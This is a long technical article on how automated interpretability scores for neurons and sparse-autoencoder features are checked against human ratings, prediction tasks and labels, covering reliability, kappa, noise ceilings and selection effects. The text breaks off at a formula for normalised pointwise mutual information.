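# Testing automated interpretability scores against human-labelled data

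## What is scored, and what it is checked against

Automated interpretability is the use of one AI model to describe the inner parts of another. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of numbers, and researchers want to know what particular numbers represent, such as whether part of a language model responds to legal prose or to dates. People can work this out by hand for a few parts at a time, but modern models have millions. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. There were 307,200 descriptions, too many for people to read, so GPT-4 graded them as well. Much of the field has copied both steps, and the grades are called automated interpretability scores. A score is useful only if it goes up when the description gets better, and researchers have mostly tested this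 by comparing the scores with people's judgements and labels.

### Units, features and explanations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron's number, called its activation, may be zero on one token and large on the next. The usual complaint about neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them.

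Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common remedy for neurons that respond to more than one thing. An SAE is a small network that learns to reproduce the activity of a larger model. Its single hidden layer is much wider than that activity, but only a few of the layer's outputs may be non-zero at once. Each hidden output is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that it will respond to one recognisable thing. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

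An invented feature, for example, stays at zero on most text. In a sentence about a late train, it reaches 9 on "Nairobi" but stays at zero on "train", "late" and "Thursday". In other passages it reaches 8 on "Ohio" and 7 on "Lisbon". A language model, called the explainer, reads a batch of such passages and writes the explanation "names of places". Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked, at a cost of about $200 per million features.

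For Oikarinen and colleagues, the goal of such an explanation is a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an input to the unit's activation. "Names of places" is too narrow if the feature also fires on the names of football clubs, and too broad if it doesn't fire on the names of rivers and mountains. Even if it correctly describes the inputs that activate the feature, it can mislead someone who wants to know how the feature affects the model's output. For example, if the model starts to write about flights and hotels when researchers artificially raise the feature's activation, "travel" describes that effect better.

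This kind of mismatch seems common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that describes both the input and output sides of a feature. Among features whose two descriptions both passed their tests, a language model judged that the descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent.

### Three families of scores

Automated scoring methods grade an explanation of a feature, such as "names of places", by how well a second language model, the scorer, can use it to predict where the feature fires. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. In detection, it predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage, and in fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words fit the explanation.

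Coherence scores measure how well the items that activate a unit belong together. For example, a set of passages about Nairobi, Ohio and Lisbon is more coherent than a set about Nairobi, tax law and the colour green. These scores can be computed without a written explanation of the unit.

Causal faithfulness tests change the model. Researchers amplify or remove a feature and check whether the output shifts in the way the explanation implies.

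Feldhus and Kopf (2025) divide the measures differently in their survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. They use five groups, one of which is human evaluation itself.

Researchers use these scores to make practical decisions. Paulo and colleagues want to use them to filter out bad explanations, tune the explainer and identify poor-quality SAEs. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, compares SAE designs by an explanation score on 128 features from each, and concludes that the new training does not significantly harm interpretability. Liu and colleagues feed the scores back to their agent, which rewrites an explanation for up to ten rounds until the scores pass fixed thresholds. Across 250 features, the share that passed every threshold rose from 8 to 80 per cent. If a score is flawed, such a loop can build the flaw into the explanations.

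There is already reason to doubt some of the rankings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together these choices explained more of the variation in scores than SAE design did, for all four scores and both models in the study. A paper that ranks SAE designs by such a score may therefore be measuring differences in test set-up instead. According to *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), those affected by unreliable scores include readers of papers that rank SAEs or explainers, and anyone who rests a safety claim on them. If a developer reports that a model contains a feature for deception, the claim depends on evidence that the label fits the feature, and that evidence is often a score. Oikarinen and colleagues call the testing of such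 scores "meta-evaluation".

### Four kinds of human reference data

The human side of the comparison takes several forms, and they are not interchangeable.

**Ratings of an explanation.** Researchers show people an explanation with some of the evidence for it and ask how good it is. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two researchers with experience of SAEs rated explanations of 40 features on a five-point scale, without seeing the automated scores or each other's answers. Such ratings show only whether people find an explanation convincing on the evidence they are shown. If that evidence were six passages that mention six cities, raters would give "names of places" full marks, even if the feature did not activate on any river in the corpus.

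**Performance on a prediction task.** People do the scorer's job by reading the explanation and guessing whether the unit fires on a new passage. This tests whether the explanation gives a person enough information to predict the unit's behaviour. The guesses are checked against the unit's real activations, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a paper on SAEs for medical search, five medical experts did this on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Their averaged answers correlated at 0.81 with the real activations and classified 27 of 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the unit fired when the experts predicted it would not. The units came from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result shows that the highest-scoring explanations work for people, but not whether low-scoring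 ones fail them.

**Labels of what an input contains.** People can also label the data without knowing anything about the network, noting for example that a photograph shows a bird with a red crown or that a word names a place. Researchers then measure how closely a unit's activation follows the label. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match SAE features from image models to human-annotated concepts this way, without a new user study. They check the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. Such labels can show whether a unit tracks a concept only if someone has annotated that concept. With every place name in a corpus tagged, researchers could detect the feature that ignores rivers, which the raters above would miss. But a feature that tracks something real that isn't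 among the labels would get no credit, a drawback that Feldhus and Kopf also note.

**Hand-made analyses of a mechanism.** In a few cases, experts have traced how several parts of a model work together on a task. The best-known analysis covers how the small model GPT-2 handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 which attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) produce this completion. Some detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers can use such an analysis to test whether an automatic method recovers a mechanism that people have already established. These analyses take a great deal of labour, and few exist. Feldhus and Kopf call for a benchmark of components with agreed "gold"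 descriptions, which would let researchers grade single explanations with some of the same certainty.

### Reliability and validity

The terms for judging a score come from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence or political freedom. A score is reliable if it repeats when it should, and valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) classes random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

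A detection score is unreliable if the explanation "names of places" gets 0.9 on one random draw of passages and 0.6 on the next, with nothing else changed. If it gets 0.9 every time because the scorer gives high scores to short explanations whatever the feature does, the score is reliable but invalid, and repeating the test won't reveal the fault.

van der Ben and colleagues express reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

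ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a single feature's score varies when researchers change something that should not affect it. They read a reliability value below 0.5 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as good. They do not assess validity, but treat reliability as a precondition for it. This is the right order, because a score that mostly reflects chance cannot be a valid measure of an explanation's quality.

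Validity requires more than one kind of evidence, and comparison with people is one of them. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a paper on automatic measures of text quality, calls agreement with human labels criterion validity, meaning correlation with a reference standard. Chehbouni and colleagues call it convergent validity, meaning that two measures of the same thing agree. Under that second definition, the human labels are another measurement that needs its own supporting evidence, rather than the standard.

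Chehbouni and colleagues have good reason to use the more cautious word. One of their cases is SummEval, a collection of human-rated summaries that many researchers have used to test language models as judges. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each for fluency from 1 to 5. Three later papers asked language models to judge fluency. One kept the original definition but added irrelevant material, one used its own definition, and one gave none. The scales changed too. The humans and the models were therefore answering different questions, so a correlation between their ratings is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

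### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and they would perform better with the system than without it, even though the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model worked.

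Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They conclude that human ratings measure plausibility, and that researchers should keep both ratings and human "gold" labels out of any test of faithfulness.

The rule applies most strongly to ratings. It applies less to prediction tasks, where every answer is checked against the network's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves discuss having people predict a model's decisions as a way to measure how well an explanation reproduces those decisions. Concept labels fall somewhere in between, because people judge what the input contains but the activations come from the network. Even a perfect match between label and activation shows only which inputs activate the unit. "Names of places" could predict every activation of the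 invented feature and still leave out its connection to flights and hotels, which is why researchers usually test faithfulness by intervening on the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read must leave something out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and adds that a check counts only if it could have refuted the explanation.

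### Correlation, agreement and kappa

Most comparisons of automated scores with human judgements report a correlation. Pearson's r is the covariance of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the pairs lie along a straight line. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the items. If five explanations have automated scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and average human ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, ρ is 1 because the order is identical. Pearson's r is 0.91 because the jump from 0.4 to 0.9 keeps the points from lying on a straight line. Neither measure is affected by a constant error, so r and ρ stay the same if a scorer marks every explanation 0.3 too high.

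For yes-or-no answers, researchers often report percent agreement, which can flatter badly when one answer is rare. Imagine two people who go through 100 passages and mark where the place-name feature should fire. Each marks five, and they have none in common. They agree on the 90 passages that neither marked, so their agreement is 90 per cent, although they never once agreed on a place name. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

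κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. In the example, pₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and κ is −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

The two raters in the study by Liu and colleagues agreed on 92.5 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.826. When they chose among three labels for the relation between a feature's inputs and its effects, they agreed on 70.0 per cent, with a kappa of 0.576. These kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent agreement on pass or fail and about 29 per cent on the three labels.

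*C²R* reports that its scorer, GPT-5-mini, matched human answers 97.3 per cent of the time, with a Pearson correlation of 0.74, and cites both figures as support for the scorer. If the features were inactive on most of the test passages, the correlation is the more informative figure, because a scorer that always answered "no" would also have matched the human answers most of the time.

### The noise ceiling

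People disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own answers of the week before. Even a perfect score cannot correlate perfectly with labels that are partly noise. The highest correlation that the noise allows is the noise ceiling, and it follows from a formula that Charles Spearman introduced in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the labels)

The true r is the correlation that two measurements would have without noise. The formula assumes that their errors are unrelated. Reliability here means the correlation between two independent repeats of the same measurement.

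Suppose an automated score and human judgement truly correlate at 0.90, but two runs of the score correlate at 0.81 and two separate panels of raters correlate at 0.64. The expected correlation in a study is then 0.90 × √(0.81 × 0.64), or about 0.65. Readers who took this as the true correlation would underrate the score. Even a true correlation of 1 would appear as only 0.72, or as √0.64 = 0.80 if the score were perfectly repeatable.

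In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) calculated both kinds of ceiling for models that predict how authentic an AI-generated image looks to people. To estimate the reliability of the ratings, they split 25 raters at random into groups of 12 and 13, correlated the two groups' averages, repeated this 20 times, and corrected the result because averages from half the raters are noisier than averages from all of them.

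Averaging ratings from more people raises the highest possible correlation with those ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses the standard Spearman–Brown formula, in which the average of n raters has a reliability of n × r₁ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r₁), where r₁ is the reliability of a single rater. The lowest single-rater reliability in that paper is 0.245, which limits the correlation to at most 0.49. Averaging eight such raters increases the reliability to 0.72 and the maximum correlation to 0.85.

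*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling from the spread of ratings on each item. This method also works when some items have more ratings than others, and the paper recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. On a set of speech recordings, a model that predicts sound quality correlated at 0.873 with human ratings, against a ceiling of 0.954. On the clean recordings alone, the correlation fell to 0.621 and the ceiling fell to 0.816. Noisy ratings explain part of the drop in correlation. The rest is due to the model, which reached 92 per cent of the ceiling on the full set but only 76 per cent on the clean recordings.

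Cumlin also shows that the square of the ceiling equals the correlation between two similar panels of raters, so agreement between people is lower than the ceiling. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the automated score had a Spearman correlation of 0.809 with one rater and 0.777 with the other, while the raters correlated at 0.865 with each other. If 0.865 is the reliability of one rater, a perfect score would reach about 0.93, so the automated score is further from the ceiling than a comparison with 0.865 suggests. These figures are rough because the study, with 40 features and two ratings each, falls short of both of Cumlin's minimums.

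A ceiling accounts only for random error. If every rater takes "Washington" for a city in passages about the president, their agreement raises the ceiling even though the labels are wrong. A score can also come close to the ceiling for the wrong reason. Several of the image models that Re Depaolini and Hasson tested reached about 80 per cent of the ceiling for authenticity ratings, but those in the VGG family did so mainly by tracking the picture's technical quality.

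## Do scores of written explanations agree with human raters?

The scorer does a different task in simulation, detection and fuzzing, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. The human task also varies between the studies that compare these scores with people. In some, people judged the explanation, and in others they made predictions themselves, as the scorer does.

### Three procedures on one sentence

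In the sentence "The late train left Nairobi on Thursday", with each word as one token, the invented place-name feature has an activation of 9 on "Nairobi" and 0 on the other six words.

For simulation, researchers give the scorer the explanation and the sentence but hide the activations. The scorer predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token. The simulation score is Pearson's r between the predicted and the real values. These are invented predictions from two explanations:

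| | The | late | train | left | Nairobi | on | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "names of places" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "travel" | 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The explanation "names of places" scores 0.97, and "travel" scores 0.43. In practice, a score is calculated from the pooled tokens of many passages, usually chosen by top-and-random sampling, which has its own bias.

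For detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five passages in random order, then answers 1 for each passage in which it expects the feature to fire and 0 for the others. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced detection and fuzzing, normally test an explanation on 100 passages in which the feature fires, spread evenly over weak and strong activations, and 100 in which it does not. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. On the Nairobi sentence, a scorer would probably answer 1 with either explanation. "Travel" scores lower on passages like "She missed the early train home", which describes a journey but names no place.

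For fuzzing, researchers mark some words in each passage, and the scorer decides whether every marked word fits the explanation. The right answer is yes if they mark "Nairobi" and no if they mark "late" and "on". Fuzzing and simulation both depend on the exact words, but in fuzzing the scorer only has to check a proposed set of words, not find them. The marks can also act as cues that raise the score even when the explanation is no better.

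The newer scores are attractive mainly because they are cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with the open model Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. The cheapest form of simulation costs $3,600 and requires access to token probabilities that the makers of leading closed models do not provide. Without that access, the scorer must predict one token at a time, which costs $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

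### OpenAI's contractors

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced simulation scoring in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and also hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), one reason for the human check was that language models both wrote the explanations and used them to predict neurons' activations. An explanation might therefore help GPT-4 make those predictions in a way that no person could follow.

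The contractors saw text excerpts with a neuron's activations highlighted, and rated and ranked several explanations of that neuron. They tended to prefer the explanation with the higher simulation score, and did so more consistently when the scores were far apart. This is evidence against the worry that the models share a private code.

The contractors compared explanations of the same neuron, so their preferences could not simply reflect that some neurons are easier to describe than others. Many later studies lack this strength. Researchers need this kind of evidence to choose between two explainers, or between two drafts of an explanation.

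However, preferring one explanation to others doesn't show that it is good, and most of GPT-4's explanations were poor by the paper's own measure. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, with an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. In one layer that Atkinson and Feucht describe, the average score was 0.147. The contractors' choices are therefore better evidence about how mediocre explanations rank against each other than about what a high score means.

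OpenAI also found that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations of neurons than people did. But two years later, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of SAE features by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as human ones.

### Cheaper scores against simulation and against people

Paulo and colleagues computed five automated scores for the same 800 explanations and correlated them with one another. For a second comparison, with human judgment, they asked people to judge how each of 81 explanations related to particular passages, 700 in all. The raters chose among four options, from "not related to the text" to a statement that the explanation describes the activation of the tokens. Each explanation's human score was its average rating over at least five passages.

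Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they tested embedding scoring and surprisal scoring. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and each passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It costs only about $50 per 100,000 features. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the words of the passage. The table gives Spearman correlations.

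| Score | With simulation (800 explanations) | With human ratings (81 explanations) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings, and fuzzing cost much less than simulation. Its lead over simulation and detection is uncertain because, with 81 explanations, its correlation of 0.69 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the correlations for both. Its lead over embedding and surprisal, which agreed least with the ratings, is much more certain.

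The raters' task may also have favoured fuzzing. The top option on their scale refers to the activation of particular tokens, and in fuzzing the scorer also judges particular tokens. The wording of the options also suggests that raters mostly saw passages in which the feature fired. If so, they had little chance to mark down an explanation for being too broad. For example, if a feature fires only on place names, the explanation "proper nouns" fits "Nairobi", "Ohio" and "Lisbon". Raters could see that it is too broad only from passages that contain people's names, where the feature does not fire.

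Unlike OpenAI's contractors, these raters judged explanations of many different features. Some features respond to a single word and others to something diffuse, and both people and scorers will give higher marks to explanations of the simple ones. That is enough to produce a sizeable correlation, even if good and mediocre explanations of the same feature received similar scores. The result therefore supports using fuzzing to filter out badly explained features more than using it to improve explanations.

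The same explanation can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. One feature's explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details, often in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised marked words such as "is needed". It scored only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any English passage contains such a verb and the explanation didn't specify the context in which the verb mattered.

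Another feature responded to web addresses with query parameters. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily tell a marked link from marked ordinary text, but could not predict which pieces of the link would activate the feature. The explanation would be good enough for someone who wants to know roughly what the feature is for, but not for someone who wants to reproduce its activations. A single human rating does not distinguish these two purposes, which is one reason to use more than one score, as Paulo and colleagues advise.

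Part of the disagreement comes from how well the scoring model can do its task. On a subset of 100 features, the correlation between fuzzing and simulation scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama as the simulator. A low simulation score can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the simulator could not do the task.

### People in the scorer's place

In most of the latest studies, people do a version of the model's task. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators 30 SAE features. For each feature, the annotators read the same activating passages as the explainer, wrote their own explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. The three annotators' predictions (450 each) matched GPT-5-mini's in 97.8, 96.7 and 97.6 per cent of cases.

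The annotators never judged the model's explanations. The study compares a person who explains and predicts with a pair of models that do the same. If both succeed, the feature is probably easy to understand, which suits the paper's purpose of comparing SAEs. Their success is weaker evidence that the score distinguishes good explanations from bad ones, because the person and the models worked from different explanations.

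The Pearson correlations in the same study were lower, at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. These are compatible with match rates of 97 per cent because the match rate counts individual predictions, while the correlation compares scores for whole features. Jin and colleagues score each feature by the share of predictions that were right. Their SAEs averaged between 0.88 and 0.92, so the model made one or two mistakes in 15 predictions on a typical feature. When most features have almost the same score, a single different answer can reorder them.

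An invented example shows the size of the effect. A model makes 15 predictions for each of 30 features. It gets all 15 right on ten features, 14 right on fifteen and 12 right on five. A person gives the same answers except for one prediction on each of 12 features. On six of these, the person makes one mistake where the model made none. On the other six, the person correctly answers the only prediction the model got wrong. The two match on 438 of 450 predictions, or 97.3 per cent, and their feature scores correlate at 0.80. If the five features on which both did worst are removed, the match rate drops only slightly, to 96.8 per cent, but the correlation falls to exactly zero.

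The correlation in this example depends entirely on the five poor features. A score that reliably finds poor features is useful, but this correlation doesn't show that the score can make fine distinctions among good ones. In the main results of Jin and colleagues, four of the five SAE designs had average scores between 0.912 and 0.924. A user study on 30 features cannot show that people would notice a difference that small.

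Jin and colleagues also had GPT-5 repeat the scoring. Its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE design, which is somewhat better agreement than GPT-5-mini had with most of the human raters. Models from one developer may share biases that people don't have, so agreement between them is a poor substitute for checking scores against human raters.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation to images. They divided each picture into a grid of 16 patches and had one model describe every patch. The language model Gemma read the descriptions with the unit's activations, wrote an explanation, and then predicted the activations on the patches of other pictures. In their user study, people did both steps using the pictures themselves. They saw five images with the activations printed on the patches,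 wrote down what the unit responded to, and predicted whether the activation on each patch of ten more images was low, medium or high.

The task took 25 minutes on average for only two units, one for branches and one for water. The average participant's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, lower than Gemma's 0.66 and 0.88. Most participants named both concepts correctly but found it hard to predict how strongly the unit activated on each patch. A high simulation score may therefore overstate how well a person could predict the unit, even one who understands the concept.

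Across the 14 images, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that images on which Gemma predicted well were also easier for people. Two units are too few to test whether units with high scores are easier for people to understand.

Chiaburu and colleagues also dropped five of their 21 participants because their explanations were missing or very vague, which removes some of the people who did not understand the units. They analysed six images separately because the unit never fired on them, and a correlation is undefined when all the real values are zero. Gemma recognised that the unit did not fire on four of these six images, and seven of the 16 remaining participants recognised this for all or almost all of them.

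*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, had GPT-4o look at the passages that most strongly activate a feature and rate from 1 to 5 how consistent they were. The task did not involve predicting activations, so the rating is closer to a coherence score than to a score of a written explanation. Human annotators followed the same instructions for 100 features. They gave the same rating as GPT-4o to 91 features, differed by one point on seven and by two points on two.

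Zeng and colleagues give no correlation or kappa. The average rating for the new SAEs was about 4.4, so most ratings were probably high and considerable agreement would be expected by chance. Suppose people and GPT-4o each gave 55 per cent of features a 5, 35 per cent a 4 and 10 per cent a 3. They would agree on 43.5 per cent by chance, and kappa would be (0.91 − 0.435) ÷ (1 − 0.435), or 0.84, which is still strong agreement.

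The annotators' 91 per cent agreement with a model on a five-point scale is so high that a figure for agreement among the annotators would be valuable. In the study by Liu and colleagues, two experienced researchers choosing among three labels agreed on only 70 per cent of features. If people normally disagree that often on such ratings, the 91 per cent figure needs an explanation.

Zeng and colleagues also compare how people and GPT-4o sorted the features into four types, such as features tied to one word and features for a broader concept. They report that people and GPT-4o assigned a similar share of features to each type. For broader concepts, the shares were 42 per cent and 38 per cent. Similar shares are weak evidence of agreement, because two judges could each put 40 per cent of features in a category and have none in common.

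### Testing only the best units

The annotators in *ScopeSAE* saw only features that had passed a filter for strong activation and at least four active contexts. About a third of the SAE's 16,384 features passed. The selection was much narrower in *Explanations that Transfer*, where the five medical experts' 30 units came from the 60 with the highest automated scores. Those 60 were the top 2.5 per cent of the 2,379 units that the scorer had tested on the same collection of medical texts.

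The experts used the model's explanations to predict activations on one passage for each unit. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real activations, and the language model averaged 0.44 on the same task. We can't tell from these results whether people or the model made better use of the explanations, because the model's average covers all the units in that collection, while the experts' figure covers only a sample of the best units and averages the answers of five people.

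The study tested only the top 60 units, so it also can't show how the experts would have done with units from the middle and bottom of the range. They might have done just as well with some of those, in which case using the score would mean rejecting good explanations.

Selection also lowers any correlation between the score and human judgement. If the two have a linear relation with even scatter, the correlation within a selected group is

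r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation among all units and u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all units. Suppose that r is 0.70 and the scores follow a bell curve. In the top half of units, u is 0.60 and the correlation falls to 0.51. In the top 2.5 per cent, u is 0.34 and the correlation is only 0.32. A weak correlation among the best units is therefore compatible with a good score, just as a high success rate among them is compatible with a bad one.

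Noise also inflates the highest scores, because some of those units had lucky test passages, and their scores will tend to fall on new ones. A study that selects units by score should therefore rescore them on new passages before comparing the scores with human ratings.

### When one score vouches for another

Human studies are slow, so researchers often check a new score against an established one and rely on earlier work for the link to people. This chain is weaker than it looks. Suppose a cheap score A correlates at 0.7 with an established score B, and B correlates at 0.7 with human ratings C. If all three have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

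A = 0.7 × B + a

C = 0.7 × B + c

where a and c are the parts of A and C that B does not predict. Each has a variance of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The correlation between A and C is 0.7 × 0.7 plus the covariance of a and c, and that covariance can be anything from −0.51 to 0.51. The correlation between the cheap score and the human ratings can therefore be anything from −0.02 to 1. In general, the limits are

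r(A,B) × r(B,C) ± √((1 − r(A,B)²) × (1 − r(B,C)²))

If the two links are equally strong, each must exceed 0.71 to guarantee a positive correlation between a and c, and each must reach 0.87 to guarantee a correlation of 0.5. If a and c are related only through the measure between them, their correlation is the product of the two links, which is 0.49 when each link is 0.7.

The lower limit is the worst case, in which whatever the low-compute score measures beyond B is exactly what people dislike. The data from Paulo and colleagues show the opposite pattern. Detection correlated at 0.44 with simulation, and simulation at 0.60 with people. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 0.26 for detection and people, but the measured correlation was 0.59. Fuzzing, embedding and surprisal also agreed with people better than the product suggests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of correlations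 come from samples of different sizes, but a researcher who had tested detection only against simulation would have greatly underestimated how well it agrees with people.

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) offers a clear case of such a chain. The benchmark gives a whole SAE one interpretability score without using a language model judge or written explanations. It uses 5,000 pairs of stories written by GPT-4.1. The two stories in each pair share a subject but differ sharply in perspective or context. The final score is the sum of two parts, minus a penalty based on the SAE's sparsity. The first part uses the feature whose average activation differs most between the two stories, and the second uses the feature that departs most from its average over all the stories.

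Gulko and colleagues tested the benchmark on 48 SAEs that already had interpretability scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. They treat those scores as ground truth, although SAEBench obtains them from language models that write explanations and predict activations. The two benchmarks' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson correlation of 0.70, and they ranked 77.3 per cent of SAE pairs in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

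The agreement comes partly from tuning. Without the sparsity penalty, the Spearman correlation was 0.55. Gulko and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty, kept the one that gave the highest agreement with SAEBench, and reported the result on the same SAEs. The correlation would probably be lower on a separate set of SAEs. The penalty also uses no information about what any feature means. If sparser SAEs tend to get higher SAEBench scores, a benchmark can increase its agreement with SAEBench by measuring sparsity, whether or not it also measures interpretability.

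No evidence here compares SAEBench scores with human judgement for whole SAEs. The nearest is the user study by Jin and colleagues, who ran their tests with SAEBench's code and found an average correlation of 0.74. This can't be combined with the correlation of 0.71 between CE-Bench and SAEBench, because the formula for doing so requires all three measurements to cover the same items, and the user study compares 30 features while the other result compares 48 SAEs. Even if the items matched, the two correlations would guarantee only 0.05 between CE-Bench and human judgement. An average over many features can rank SAEs correctly even when the scores of single features are noisy, but it can also rank them wrongly if the scorer slightly favours the kind of feature that one design produces.

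A direct test could be small. The 48 SAEs form 1,128 pairs, and CE-Bench and SAEBench order the two SAEs differently in 256 of them. People could judge random features from some of those 256 pairs, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Their answers would show which benchmark is closer to human judgement on pairs the benchmarks order differently.

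## Coherence scores and odd-one-out tests

The score for a written explanation depends on the explainer as well as the unit, since a clear feature can get a bad description. Coherence scores avoid this problem because they need no description. Researchers first compared such scores with human judgement in work on topic models, years before they trained SAEs on language models.

A topic model is a statistical method for finding themes in a large collection of documents. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and users usually see only the most probable ones, such as "farmers, farm, food, rice, agriculture". They must judge whether the words share a recognisable theme, much as a researcher does with the passages that activate an SAE feature.

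### Word intrusion

Researchers used to judge topic models mainly by held-out likelihood, the probability a model gives to documents it was not trained on. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether models with a better likelihood also have topics that make more sense to people. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder, and asked people to find it. The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people could not spot it by its rarity alone. Most people who see "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick "apple". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

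A topic's score is the share of people who pick the true intruder. Chang and colleagues had eight paid online workers do the task for each topic. The topics came from three kinds of topic model, each trained on newspaper and Wikipedia articles with 50, 100 and then 150 topics. One low-scoring topic included "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which was not the intruder because the model had put it in the topic.

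The correlated topic model had the best likelihood in most comparisons, but its topics scored worst when people judged them. Across all the models, these scores tended to fall as likelihood rose. The test may have been harder for the correlated topic model because it allows topics to be related, so an intruder from a closely related topic could fit almost as well as the topic's own words. But likelihood also failed to predict success on a second task, in which workers read the start of a document and picked the one topic of four that did not belong to it. Likelihood was therefore a poor substitute for human judgement, and developers needed another cheap measure.

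### Normalised pointwise mutual information

Most of them adopted normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

NPMI(x, y) = ln(p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))) ÷ (−ln p(x, y))

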